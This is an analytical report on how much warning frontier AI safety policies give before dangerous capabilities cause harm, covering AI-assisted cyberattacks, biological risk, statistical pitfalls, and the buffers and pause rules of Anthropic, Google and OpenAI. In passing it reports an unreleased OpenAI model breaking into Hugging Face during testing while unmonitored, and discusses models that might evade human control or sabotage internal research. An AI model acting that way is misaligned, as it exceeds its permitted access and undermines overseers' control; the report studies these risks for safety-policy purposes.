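Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. Defenders who relied on the trend would have expected this level of skill around November, so they would have had about seven months less to prepare than they expected.

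It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262 percent above their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The ability to find new flaws therefore has no clear starting date.

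Other developers soon came close. Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), published five weeks after the announcement, cites outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI disagreed about the standard GPT-5.5, estimating that it was only two to three months ahead of trend, and noted that some comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

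In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers then issued fixes at a record rate. But in late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

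Then, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The earlier reports may have covered a different kind of attack. If not, experts took about two months to recognize the rise, which means that harm, like a capability, can be detected late.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC linked these attacks to software that lets AI agents carry out an attack, not to Mythos Preview. Security teams had designed such tools to test their own defenses, but attackers were combining them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already obtain, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough.

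The rise in attacks therefore followed Mythos Preview by about five months, but it may have depended on skills that earlier models already had. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It is also uncertain when the harm began. In August, before the rise the NCSC described, researchers reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

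The table shows how much the measured interval depends on these choices. It is only an illustration, because the NCSC didn't name the models that attackers used.

| Start of the interval | To the report of the Taiwan attack | To the start of the rise | To the NCSC's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 9 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 months | 5 months | 7.5 months |

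### Biological weapons

Developers have also warned about biological weapons, but there is no known harm comparable to the rise in cyberattacks. Toner quotes OpenAI's statement that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for this capability had begun. Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, and 19 months later the predicted harm has not appeared.

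The lack of harm so far could mean that the tests overstated how much the models could help, that the safeguards worked, or that the harm is still coming. Few people want to make a biological weapon, and advice alone isn't enough to make one, so the delay between capability and harm in cyberattacks is a poor guide to the delay for biological weapons.

### Harms that haven't happened yet

The interval in the biological case has lasted at least 19 months, and nobody knows how long it will be. Statisticians call such an interval censored. Researchers who study only completed intervals leave out the longest ones.

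Suppose ten dangerous capabilities appeared a year ago. Five led to harm after six months, and the other five will do so after 42 months. The average interval is 24 months, but the completed ones average six. A developer that needs nine months to prepare, judging only from the completed intervals, would conclude that it is always too late, although it has enough time in half of the cases.

Researchers can do better by counting the unfinished intervals too. If they assume the monthly chance of harm is constant, they can estimate the average interval by dividing the total months observed by the number of harms. The five completed intervals add up to 30 months and the five unfinished ones to 60, so the estimate is 90/5, or 18 months. This is closer to 24 months but still too short because the monthly chance isn't constant, and researchers can't tell that from one year of data.

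Treating the unfinished intervals as false alarms would be a worse mistake. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) appeared on 20 May, only six weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Six weeks without a disaster was little evidence either way, since even the shortest lag in AISI's tests was four months.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

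A warning that prompts people to prevent harm can look like a false alarm. If software makers had fixed enough flaws after the Five Eyes warning to prevent any rise in attacks, the warning would have seemed mistaken.

Suppose six of ten warnings are about real dangers, and good protection prevents five of the six harms. Observers see one harm after ten warnings and put the false-alarm rate at 90 percent, although only 40 percent were false. A developer that raised its alert threshold because of this record would weaken the protection that prevented the five harms.

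This also makes it harder to correct for censoring. The usual methods assume that observations end for reasons unrelated to how close the harm was. But people tend to add protection first where they think harm is near, and then nobody can observe when the harm would have come without it.

Warnings about capabilities are easier to check than warnings about harm. A filter on a released model doesn't stop the next model from reaching the capability threshold, so a developer can still find out whether its capability forecast was right, unless it pauses development.

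Researchers can judge whether a warning about harm was useful by comparing people who acted on it with people who did not. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. If organizations that followed this advice suffered far fewer attacks than similar ones that didn't, the warning was probably useful, even if the total number of attacks stayed low.

### What incident reports could add

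Too few intervals between capability and harm have been completed to show how widely they vary. Suppose researchers had measured *n* independent intervals, all produced by the same unchanging process. The chance that the next one would be shorter than all of them is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 25 percent with three intervals and 5 percent with 19.

For AI, developers have one cyber episode with a disputed start and end, and a biological interval that may not be over. The process is also changing, as the shrinking lag in AISI's tests shows. Any percentile they calculated from this record would be mostly guesswork.

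Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded when the attack began, when the victim noticed it, which model the attacker used and how the attacker got access to it. It would also help to know what the AI made easier for the attacker. Security companies currently disagree about AI's role. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, found that some blamed AI for bringing them more incidents than they could handle, but others did not.

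Reports should also include failed attacks. These are more common than catastrophes, so researchers would have more intervals to study. Failed attacks could also show that a warning was right even though protection prevented the harm.

Some incidents would still be missing. Attackers can run open models on their own computers, where no AI company can see them, and victims may not be able to tell which model was involved. The NCSC said current attack tools are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but future ones may be stealthier. New reporting rules can also make attacks appear to rise because more victims report them, so governments need to introduce the rules before the period they want to study.

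## How do frontier AI policies set thresholds and safety buffers?

With so little data on how long warnings last, developers have mostly stopped putting numbers on their safety buffers. Anthropic published a number in 2023 and withdrew it a year later. The later policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe their buffers only in words, and European and American rules leave the size of the buffer to the companies.

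### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy combined a sixfold safety buffer with tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts log 6 / log 10 years, or 9.3 months. A model that crosses the alert threshold just after a test can go unnoticed for up to 7.2 months, until the next fourfold increase, which leaves as little as 2.1 months of the buffer.

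| Yearly growth in effective compute | Length of the buffer | Longest wait for a test | Time left after that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.3 months | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 100-fold | 4.7 months | 3.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,225-fold | 3.0 months | 2.3 months | 0.7 months |

If models start to improve as much in six months as they used to in a year, tenfold yearly growth becomes hundredfold and all the times halve. The 35-fold figure is Anthropic's rough estimate of average yearly growth from 2018 to 2024, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and 1,225-fold (35 × 35) is double that pace. To get 35, Anthropic multiplied yearly gains of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after pretraining.

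However fast AI progresses, the wait for the next test can use up 77 percent of the buffer, because faster progress also brings that test sooner. But the calendar time needed to run the tests and build safeguards doesn't shrink in the same way. Anthropic later aimed to finish each round of tests and decide how to respond within about a month. In the worst case, that would leave about five weeks to build safeguards at tenfold growth and two days at hundredfold growth.

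Anthropic also planned tests every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts and fine-tuning. At tenfold growth, at least 6.3 of the 9.3 months would have remained if those tests had also caught the crossing.

### Why Anthropic dropped the numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months and removed the sixfold buffer. It had found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods.

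Testing less often but more thoroughly can find a dangerous capability sooner. Suppose a quick round of tests has a 50 percent chance of finding the capability and a thorough round has a 90 percent chance. With quick rounds every three months, a developer finds the capability an average of 4.5 months after it appears. With thorough rounds every six months, the average is 3.7 months. Quick rounds would be faster only if each had more than a 58 percent chance of finding the capability. Thorough rounds have a further advantage if quick tests repeatedly miss the capability for the same reason.

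Anthropic's own estimate suggests that the longer interval also made little difference. If improvements after pretraining are worth a factor of three a year, they amount to a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. However, Anthropic called that estimate informal, and reinforcement learning has since produced large gains after pretraining.

Anthropic said it removed the sixfold buffer because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. A sixfold buffer could indeed last nine months or less than five, depending on the pace of progress. But uncertainty about the right size is usually a reason for a larger buffer, and without a specified number, outsiders couldn't tell whether the buffer had shrunk.

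Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had to make a case that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds. It ran a full round of tests when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or when six months of other improvements had built up. The six-month limit comes first if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but at 35-fold annual growth the fourfold limit is reached after 4.7 months.

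In each round of tests, staff informally forecast how much widely available techniques would improve and how well the model would do on the same tasks at the next round. The forecasts went no further than that next round, so they did not cover the months a safeguard might take to build after it. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

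### When a developer can't rule out the danger

Version 2.2 also dealt with uncertainty by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says OpenAI has likewise treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

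A rule like this makes the alarm go off earlier as models approach a threshold, even if the test results don't change. Suppose a test flags 84 percent of dangerous models and 16 percent of harmless ones, and a developer considers a danger ruled out when its probability is below 5 percent. If the developer initially estimates a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, a clean result lowers the estimate to 2 percent. If the initial estimate is 30 percent, because earlier models were already close to the threshold, the same result lowers it only to 7.5 percent, so the developer has to add safeguards.

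The rule also gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, since weak tests can rule out little. But the rule can cause long false alarms. Anthropic warned that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Neither company says how unlikely a danger has to be before it counts as ruled out. A company that considers a danger ruled out at a 20 percent probability will act much later than one that requires 1 percent.

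Anthropic currently worries most about people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against them. These protections began as a response to a warning, but they are now in effect a standing safeguard that largely doesn't depend on further warnings.

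### A trigger based on a forecast

Version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect in February 2026, replaced the fixed testing interval with a reporting schedule. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that Anthropic starts using internally just after that date could go about seven months before a report covers it. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly more risk of sabotage or runaway AI research than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so any delay in recognizing the risk also delays the analysis.

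The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy depends partly on a forecast. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. For this second test, the doubling must plausibly come in large part from AI doing the research, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

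When Anthropic said in its November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold, it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A forecast can save time because a doubling in the pace of progress is slow to show up in data. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and at double the pace it grows 81-fold. After three months, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 1.7 at the normal pace and 3 at the doubled pace. If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, nobody could tell the two paces apart. Even after six months, when the factors are 3 and 9, the ranges of possible measurements would overlap slightly.

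But Anthropic doesn't say how likely the doubling has to be, or how soon, before the company "expects" it. Suppose the safeguards take nine months, and the company acts when it thinks the danger is more likely than not to arrive within nine months. It then has a 50 percent chance of being late, however good its forecast is. To reduce that to 5 percent with a lognormal lead time, it would have to act when its median forecast put the danger 15 months away if σ is 0.3, or 40 months away if σ is 0.9. A trigger such as "more than a 5 percent chance within nine months" would cover both cases.

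The forecast may not have gained Anthropic much time in this case. A few days before the filing, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although that estimate was uncertain and used a different baseline.

Forecasts are also harder to check than test scores, particularly when the evidence is confidential, and a company can skew them in whichever direction suits it. Anthropic's partial remedy is outside review. Once it has met the research threshold, it must get a review of any risk report from which it has removed important information, and it asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days.

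Anthropic has changed what counts as meeting the threshold. In 2025, it compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024. In July 2026, it added that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down, reasoning that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. It acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

### Google's movable alert threshold

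Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to describing a safety buffer in the sense used here. It sets alert thresholds below "critical capability levels", Google's name for capability thresholds. An alert threshold should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer looks too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

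Suppose a developer tests every six months while effective compute grows tenfold a year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3.2 between tests, so the alert threshold has to be at least that far below the critical level. If the pace doubles, effective compute grows tenfold between tests, and the developer has to either widen the buffer to a factor of ten or keep it at 3.2 and test every three months. Google doesn't give a number for its buffer or its testing interval.

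Even a buffer that meets Google's definition may leave no time to respond, because a model just below the alert threshold at one test could reach the critical level at the next. If running the tests and building the safeguards took four months, the buffer would have to last ten months instead of six, or a factor of 6.8 at tenfold annual growth. Google also says it may choose specific protections only when a model reaches a critical level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Waiting until then would lengthen the response time.

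When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

There is good reason to let developers change their thresholds. Suppose a developer sets its alert threshold at a score of 60 on a biology test. A model scores 65, but experts find that it still can't help with the hardest laboratory steps. If the threshold stays at 60, every later model will set off the alert and staff will learn nothing from it. A threshold of 75 might give a more useful warning. Austin changed its thresholds too, when hospitals had fewer beds than planned.

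But Austin's change made the city act sooner, while a developer that raises its alert threshold acts later. The developer would also be deciding just after a model had crossed the old threshold, when it has most to gain from explaining the alert away. If the expert assessment is wrong, the developer loses warning time. At tenfold annual growth, cutting a sixfold buffer to threefold shortens the warning by 3.6 months. In Bova and colleagues' model, raising a threshold into a range where tests are weak made it very likely that the tests would miss the crossing altogether.

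A developer could reduce this risk by raising the threshold only on evidence from a different kind of test, and by being equally willing to lower it. It could also publish the old and new values so that outsiders can judge the change. Google doesn't require any of these steps.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Models that reach High need strong safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

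Before each major release, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the High or Critical capability threshold. A model that reaches these scores may already be at the threshold, so the scores alone don't provide a buffer. For earlier warning, OpenAI relies on judgment. It says it will start work on safeguards if a system seems likely to cross a threshold, even before it makes a formal decision, but it doesn't define "likely" or say how far ahead it looks.

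OpenAI's Critical level for self-improving AI has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading one is an AI agent that does research better than any human. The lagging one is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. By the time OpenAI had confirmed three months at this pace, its models would have made 15 months of progress by 2024 standards. Google's first research threshold also comes late, because a model reaches it only after Google has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially. An alert threshold set well below that level could still give Google some warning.

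OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test with the model released as GPT-6 Astra. In 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking skill in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it said it would revise the framework. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its new safeguards were good enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

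The response therefore took 27 days from the announcement to the release, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development during that time. That is much faster than the three to nine months assumed in most of the examples here. But OpenAI had already been strengthening its safeguards against hacking with each release since February, and it initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI also judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

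*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of OpenAI's framework dated from December 2023 and that the company no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI switched on monitoring only for models it expected to be dangerous. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had not monitored this one because it had underestimated what the model could do.

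OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. These are rare examples of a stated detection delay and response time, but they apply to what a model does, not to how fast its capabilities grow.

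In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life, from isolated test environments during research to safeguards against misuse after release. This makes safety depend less on any single threshold crossing.

### Watching for an earlier capability

A developer can also get more warning by watching for a precursor, a less dangerous capability that should appear before the dangerous one. Developers can often measure precursors directly, which gives them an advantage over low scores on a test of the dangerous capability.

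Anthropic used one in version 2.2. Its two research thresholds were hard to test for, so the company first checked whether any model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. As long as no model could, Anthropic considered both thresholds out of reach. Once one could, the company would start testing for the two thresholds, and it aimed to have its stricter security at least nearly ready by then.

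However, the range from two to eight hours spans two doublings of a model's time horizon, which take 14 months at METR's old pace and seven months at the new one. Two people applying the rule in good faith could start preparing more than half a year apart.

OpenAI's High level can serve as a precursor to Critical. For self-improving AI, a model is High if it helps each researcher as much as a capable engineering assistant would. At that point OpenAI requires stronger security and says it needs to have made significant progress on the larger safety investments that Critical will require. For hacking, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and in early August it could no longer rule out Critical. That was about six months' notice, which would have been too short if the Critical safeguards had needed nine months. One case is also weak evidence of how much notice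 the next High model will give.

Google added "tracked capability levels" in version 3.1 for risks that begin below its critical levels. One covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Another applies when a model is so stealthy and aware of its own situation that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. A model that reaches one of these levels needs proportionate safeguards. Google can therefore build and try out some protections before it needs the full set, much as Austin used its milder stages.

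Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research may be sensible, with milder requirements, but it hasn't added any. The main risk of relying on a precursor capability is that a model might gain the dangerous capability by a different route, or gain both in the same round of training. Developers should therefore first check on older models how often the precursor came first, and by how long.

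### Testing early or testing the final model

Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model and checks later versions for major changes. OpenAI also tests before release, but if it forecasts severe risk during development, it can test an earlier version of the model.

Testing the finished model is more accurate than testing partway through training, because the developer doesn't have to guess how much capability the remaining training will add. But the capability already exists when the result arrives. If the safeguards take three months, the release slips by three months, and thieves could steal the weights during that time. A test partway through training may let the developer start on the safeguards earlier, but it will produce more false alarms.

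Suppose a test two months before the end of training suggests that a model might cross a threshold. The safeguards will cost $20 million, and each month of delay to the release costs $100 million. Starting at once saves $200 million if the finished model does need the safeguards, and wastes $20 million if it doesn't. It is worth starting if

200p > 20(1 − p),

where p is the chance that the model will need them. That is true whenever p is above 9 percent. The calculation leaves out theft and sabotage, which would favor an even earlier start.

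The two kinds of test therefore complement each other. The early test can be rough and use few resources because developers use it only to decide when to start safety work. They can then use the final test to decide whether that work was enough. A developer that runs only the final test is relying on its willingness to delay a finished model, while one that runs only early tests could miss capabilities added in the last stage of training.

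### What the rules require

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding on these points than any American law. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in a model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full capability, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. For their most capable models, they generally have to update their reports to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

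The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or require companies to compare their estimate with the time their safeguards will take. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its public framework without giving a size. The public framework is a summary of the fuller one that the Code requires, so the public may not see a company's estimates even when the AI Office does.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but it does not require a buffer or a forecast. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an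 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements for frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It was due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to the government, but neither sets a deadline for having safeguards ready before an incident occurs. A company could comply with either law while expecting its safeguards to be late, provided that it described its process honestly and followed it.

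### Can outsiders calculate the chance of being late?

| Text | When tests or reports are due | Margin below the threshold | Lead time or response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests every fourfold increase or three months | Sixfold in effective compute | Lead time follows from the buffer |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Tests every fourfold increase or six months | "Sufficiently" far below | About a month for testing |
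| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Reports every three to six months | No fixed margin | Deadlines for reports and reviews only |
| Google, version 3.1 | Tests before first release and after major changes | Enough to last until the next assessment | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Tests before each major release | No fixed margin | Not stated |
| EU Code | Reports at least every six months for top models | "Appropriate" | Estimate of when models will exceed the highest tier so far |
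| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Framework reviews each year | Not required | Deadlines for reporting only |

None of these texts gives the probability that safeguards will be late, but the 2023 policy contains enough numbers to estimate it. The estimate here assumes that testing takes one month, the safeguards take three more, and a model is equally likely to cross the alert threshold at any time between tests. With a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold buffer, the safeguards would be late 26 percent of the time if effective compute grew tenfold a year, 56 percent if it grew 35-fold and 81 percent if it grew a hundredfold. Anthropic planned to pause training in such cases, so late safeguards would have delayed training but not necessarily left a model unprotected.

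If the tests every three months had also caught the crossing, the chance of being late would have dropped to zero at tenfold growth and 32 percent at 35-fold growth, though it would still have been 78 percent at hundredfold growth. People outside these companies cannot repeat this calculation for version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, or for Google's and OpenAI's policies, because it requires the size of the buffer, which they don't know.

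## What if safeguards cannot be ready in time?

When safeguards are late, a developer has to use a quicker measure or withhold the model. How often safeguards are late depends largely on the response time, which ranges from days for some safeguards to years for others.

### Days, months and years

The quickest safeguards are blunt. Within days, a company that already has the software can refuse all questions on a topic, send them to a weaker model, or limit access to a few trusted customers. But these measures also block medical researchers and other legitimate users.

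It takes months to build safeguards that stop misuse without blocking legitimate users. The best-known example is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections Anthropic activated in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that its models might help people make biological weapons. These protections include classifiers that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and stronger security for model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also required the company to show that its protections would resist persistent attackers and that staff would fix new jailbreaks quickly. The company expected the security work to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Anthropic first described ASL-3 in September 2023, 20 months before activating it, though it may not have worked on it the whole time.

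Another project has clearer dates. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching the combined ability of all the outsiders in its reward program to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months and almost three months ahead of its target. The reward programs it used for comparison ran from 20 April to 11September, so gathering evidence that the new system worked took nearly five months. An estimate of building time alone would have left this out.

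Security against governments takes longest. Many companies use security levels from RAND, a US research organization. METR policy director Painter (2025) explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that level SL3 should deter hackers who don't work for a state, while higher levels aim to deter states as well. Painter also noted that people disagree about how far states can be deterred. The burden also depends on a company's size. A developer with 30 employees might have to stop its research and put everyone on security.

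Anthropic's 2025 policy required protection against attacks by states once AI could dramatically speed up AI research. In July 2026, the company was still planning exploratory projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Nobody can reliably estimate the response time for a safeguard that hasn't been invented yet, but three years is a reasonable example.

The table compares three response times, ignoring detection delay. As in the newsvendor example, the lead time is lognormal with a median of 12 months, and σ measures its spread. The last two columns show the median lead time that would give a 5 percent chance of being late.

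| Response time | Chance of being late if σ = 0.3 | Chance of being late if σ = 0.9 | Median needed if σ = 0.3 | Median needed if σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.4 months | 1 month |
| Eight months | 9% | 33% | 13 months | 35 months |
| Three years | Almost 100% | 89% | 59 months | 158 months |

No realistic alert could give enough time for the three-year project. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, 59 months of warning covers more than 16 doublings. For a model that becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the alert threshold would have to be under two seconds, which is about GPT-2's time horizon in 2019. A developer that will need such a safeguard should start on it without waiting for a warning and then keep it in place.

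### A plan in stages

A developer can give each safeguard a trigger that suits its response time.

| Stage | When it starts | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Immediately, without a warning | Designs safeguards, builds prototypes, rehearses a pause and starts projects that take years |
| Build | At an early alert, set far enough ahead for the safeguard's response time | Builds and checks the full safeguard |
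| Apply interim measures | When the danger could arrive before the full safeguard | Blocks topics, restricts access or isolates the weights |
| Pause | When interim measures don't protect people well enough | Stops training, or withholds or withdraws the model |

Preparation is worth paying for even if a company counts only its own costs. With the wide spread of lead times, the eight-month safeguard is late 33 percent of the time, by an average of three months when it is. If preparation cuts the response time to five months, those figures fall to 17 percent and 1.7 months, and the expected delay falls from about 1.0 months to 0.3. If the company pauses whenever the safeguard is late, and each month of pausing costs $100 million, preparation reduces the expected cost of pausing by about $74 million.

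An if-then commitment can encourage this kind of preparation. In Painter's experience, companies that adopt one hire more people for security and safety, because their leaders see that this work could delay the next model.

The second stage works only if the company acts on the early alert. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its main threshold for automated research. A company that started building safeguards in July instead of November would have almost four more months to finish them.

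### Interim measures and the training pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave the same level of assurance. For a released model, staff might block some answers, switch to a weaker model for one subject, or make the automated monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, they might keep the model's weights on a dedicated, isolated network.

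Anthropic promised that if no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. If it couldn't protect the model's weights, it would delete them. It expected to need these steps rarely.

Under the policy, Anthropic would also compare models in training with the one that needed stronger security, and pause training if a new model became at least as capable. Training could resume once the security standard was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not. The company also promised to rehearse pausing training, responding to an incident involving its model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks.

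Interim measures work best when the danger is confined to a subject that a company can block. They help less against a model that might sabotage research inside the company, where the main quick option is to use the model less. They don't work at all after a company publishes a model's weights, so full safeguards have to be in place first. Pausing training delays the next model but doesn't protect the existing one.

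Anthropic has recently used both approaches. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted this delay.

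### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In February 2026, before these delays, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were late from version 3.0 of its policy. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

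Whether a pause reduces total risk depends on how much riskier it makes other developers. Suppose five developers each add the same amount of risk. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls by a fifth. The pause raises total risk only if it makes each of the other four more than 25 percent riskier. A pause of a few weeks seems unlikely to have such a large effect, but one that left the company behind the frontier might. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of this effect.

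The company still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
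| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor has weaker measures | No promise to delay, though it would strongly consider a pause |

The third situation may be the usual one. Amodei has said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. The second situation requires strong evidence about every close competitor's safeguards, which is hard to get.

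In February 2026, Anthropic changed its requirement for security against states into a recommendation for the whole industry. Nine months later, it said it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Critics can cite this timing as evidence that companies drop commitments that start to constrain them. The evidence is imperfect, because Anthropic had also revised the threshold and based its decision on future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) noted that Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

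However, the old promise always had conditions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out an escape clause that originally covered only an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Painter says the original idea behind such clauses was that a company may continue if it thinks stopping would make matters worse, but it should tell the authorities that the risk is intolerable and call for government action.

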